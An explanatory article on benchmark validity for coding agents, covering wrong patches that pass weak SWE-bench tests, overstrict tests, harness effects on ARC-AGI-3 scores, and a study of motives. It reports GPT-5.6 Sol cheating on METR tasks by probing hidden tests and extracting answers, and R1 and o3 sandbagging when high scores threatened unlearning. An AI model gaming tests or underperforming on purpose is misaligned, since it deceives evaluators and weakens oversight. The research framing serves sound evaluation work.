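The example simplifies a real case from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The original test for a curve-fitting function covered only data with gaps in both `x` and `y`. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lengths then differed. The patch passed the test but fails when only `x` has a gap. If each list has one gap in a different row, the lengths match, so the patch would fit the curve to mismatched pairs of values without raising an error.

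### How many accepted patches are wrong

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) classified 12.5% of one agent's accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 accepted patches from three stronger agents.

SWE-bench checks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all the repository's test files, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed tests that the developers' patch passes. They then gave a language model each accepted patch and the developers' patch, and had it write tests that one passes and the other fails. These tests showed that 29.6% of the accepted patches behave differently from the developers' patch.

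| Agent | Reported score | After running all developer tests | Without any patch that behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too harsh, because a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct. The team inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One of those 51 was for a plotting library that crashed when users saved a figure in a certain format. The agent's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure has lost the link to its drawing surface. The reference fix keeps that link, but the issue didn't mention it.

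Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The 11% includes only patches that were clearly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the estimate would be about 31%.

UTBoost also compared accepted patches with the reference fix on generated tests, and two people reviewed each disagreement. It identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong, but this rate applies only to tasks known to have weak tests. UTBoost also found that SWE-bench's software parsed many test logs incorrectly, in one case treating the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, two of which the new tests had also caught.

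After both corrections, 11 of 45 agents changed rank on SWE-bench Verified, as did 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, rejected many more patches. The team had a language model write tests for the code around each reference fix. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and the team added tests to reject them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

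Part of the gap between 11% and 20% may come from different agents and more thorough tests. Another difference is that Wang and colleagues could leave a patch undecided, while a test has to accept or reject it. In one SWE-ABS example, the task was to pass a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches skip this step and fail if the password is a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so reviewers might disagree about whether the missing conversion is a bug or the new test is too strict.

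### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also deny an agent its reward for a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests require a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
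- In 18.8%, the tests check features that the task doesn't describe. One pull request fixed three problems and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed, so an agent that fixed every issue as described but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%.

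An agent that has seen the reference fix during training has an advantage on these tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. Two agents with equal programming skill can earn different scores because one has memorized more of the benchmark.

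OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which success rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher marked 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 34.1%.

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests cause few failures, so even the higher figure may be too low. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, but the tests are evidently no more thorough, because SWE-ABS could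 strengthen them for a similar share of tasks in both.

### Scores that depend on the evaluation rules

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success and what software connects the model to its task. Those choices can change a score more than switching models does.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

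| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

All three rows come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a leak instead of doing the work. Leaving those attempts out removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

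The other example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and controls what it retains from earlier turns. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for both:

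| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

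On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% Astra reached using OpenAI's own features. Using the same harness is fairer when comparing models from different companies, but the higher score may be more useful to a customer who will run Astra with those features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

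### Why one action can fit several motives

METR's records show that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an answer it was supposed to work out, but not why. The model may pursue a high score by any available means, may have misread the rules, or may have taken the exposed answer for part of the puzzle. These explanations predict the same action in that task but different actions elsewhere.

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Gerson and Aditya draw on more than 20 environments they made to describe how to build ones that distinguish between such explanations. They look for surprising behaviour with several plausible causes. They also want the user's intention to be clear, the situation to be realistic, and nothing in the environment to suggest the bad action.

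The main case study concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers told DeepSeek R1 that they were evaluating it for deployment and gave it arithmetic questions. According to a file in the environment, models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning, a kind of training that removes abilities. R1 can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

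This looks like self-preservation. However, R1's reasoning often quoted the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed" and concluded that the user wanted a low score. The two motives predict different results once the request is clear:

| Environment | If R1 does what it thinks the user wants | If R1 tries to avoid unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, unlearning for high scores | Low score | Low score |
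| Clear request to do well, unlearning for high scores | High score | Low score |
| Clear request to do badly, unlearning for low scores | Low score | High score |

Gerson and Aditya approximated the second row in two ways. R1's share of low scores fell to 6.5% with one and 4.2% with the other, close to its ordinary error rate. For OpenAI's o3, clarifying the request reduced the share from 31.6% to zero. They conclude that confusion about the user's intention fully explains the sandbagging.

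That conclusion is slightly too strong. Both edits removed the misleading sentence, but they also made the file longer. One labelled the passage about unlearning as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to the end with a note that models would not see it. A model with a weak tendency to avoid unlearning might have overlooked the passage or given it less weight. Testing the third row, which Gerson and Aditya don't report doing, would be a useful check because the two motives should again lead to opposite scores.

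The same approach could help explain why a model cheats on coding tasks. If the model stops reading exposed answers once the instructions plainly forbid it, it probably misunderstood what was allowed. If it keeps reading them and conceals this, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat, so evaluators should vary the wording before drawing conclusions about motives.

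### How much better tests can help

Running all of a project's existing tests is the simplest improvement, but it would have caught only half of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong. Generated tests catch more. Producing them with UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task in model fees and also took reviewers' time. However, both UTBoost and Wang and colleagues' method need a reference fix to compare with, and a new issue doesn't have one yet.

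A language model writing tests without a reference fix has to infer the correct output from the issue. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a generated test can repeat the misreading that produced the faulty patch. More tests can also reject valid alternatives. In one study the audit cites, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program.

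Human review helps settle such cases, but reviewers can miss flawed tests. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and later audits still found tests that were too weak or too strict. Reviewers also cannot settle a question that the issue leaves open, as with the 51 undecided patches. The project's maintainers could, and an agent that asked them before writing its patch would not have to guess. Wu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record uncertain judgements instead of labelling every patch "correct" or "incorrect".

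Hidden tests prevent an agent from trying patches until one passes. Suppose that each patch an agent writes has a 5% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The agent can see the results, makes up to 20 attempts and submits the first patch that passes. Stronger tests reduce the 10% to 2%:

| Tests | Agent finds a patch that passes | Agent submits a correct patch |
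|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 32% |
| Stronger | 77% | 55% |

The reported score falls by 19 points, while the share of correct patches rises by 23 points. Extra attempts with the original tests would raise the reported score towards 100%, but two-thirds of the submitted patches would still be wrong. Final tests whose results the agent never sees would expose many of the wrong patches if they cover different behaviour.

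Hiding the tests doesn't make them thorough, since the weak tests in SWE-bench were hidden too. A model can also find out about hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used its submissions to learn about METR's tests. A model that has memorized the reference fix can pass the tests without seeing them.

If developers use the original tests in this example as a training reward, they reward two wrong patches for every correct one. Training could then teach the model to write patches that are only good enough to pass, and this behavior might spread to tasks with better tests or to work other than programming. The SWE-bench studies don't show whether it would spread, because they examine finished patches and don't train agents. Sol's cheating doesn't show this either, because METR didn't compare Sol with a version trained on stronger tests. A direct experiment would train two copies of one model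 on the same issues, one with the original tests and the other with strengthened ones. Researchers could then give both copies new tasks where cheating is possible but the instructions clearly forbid it.
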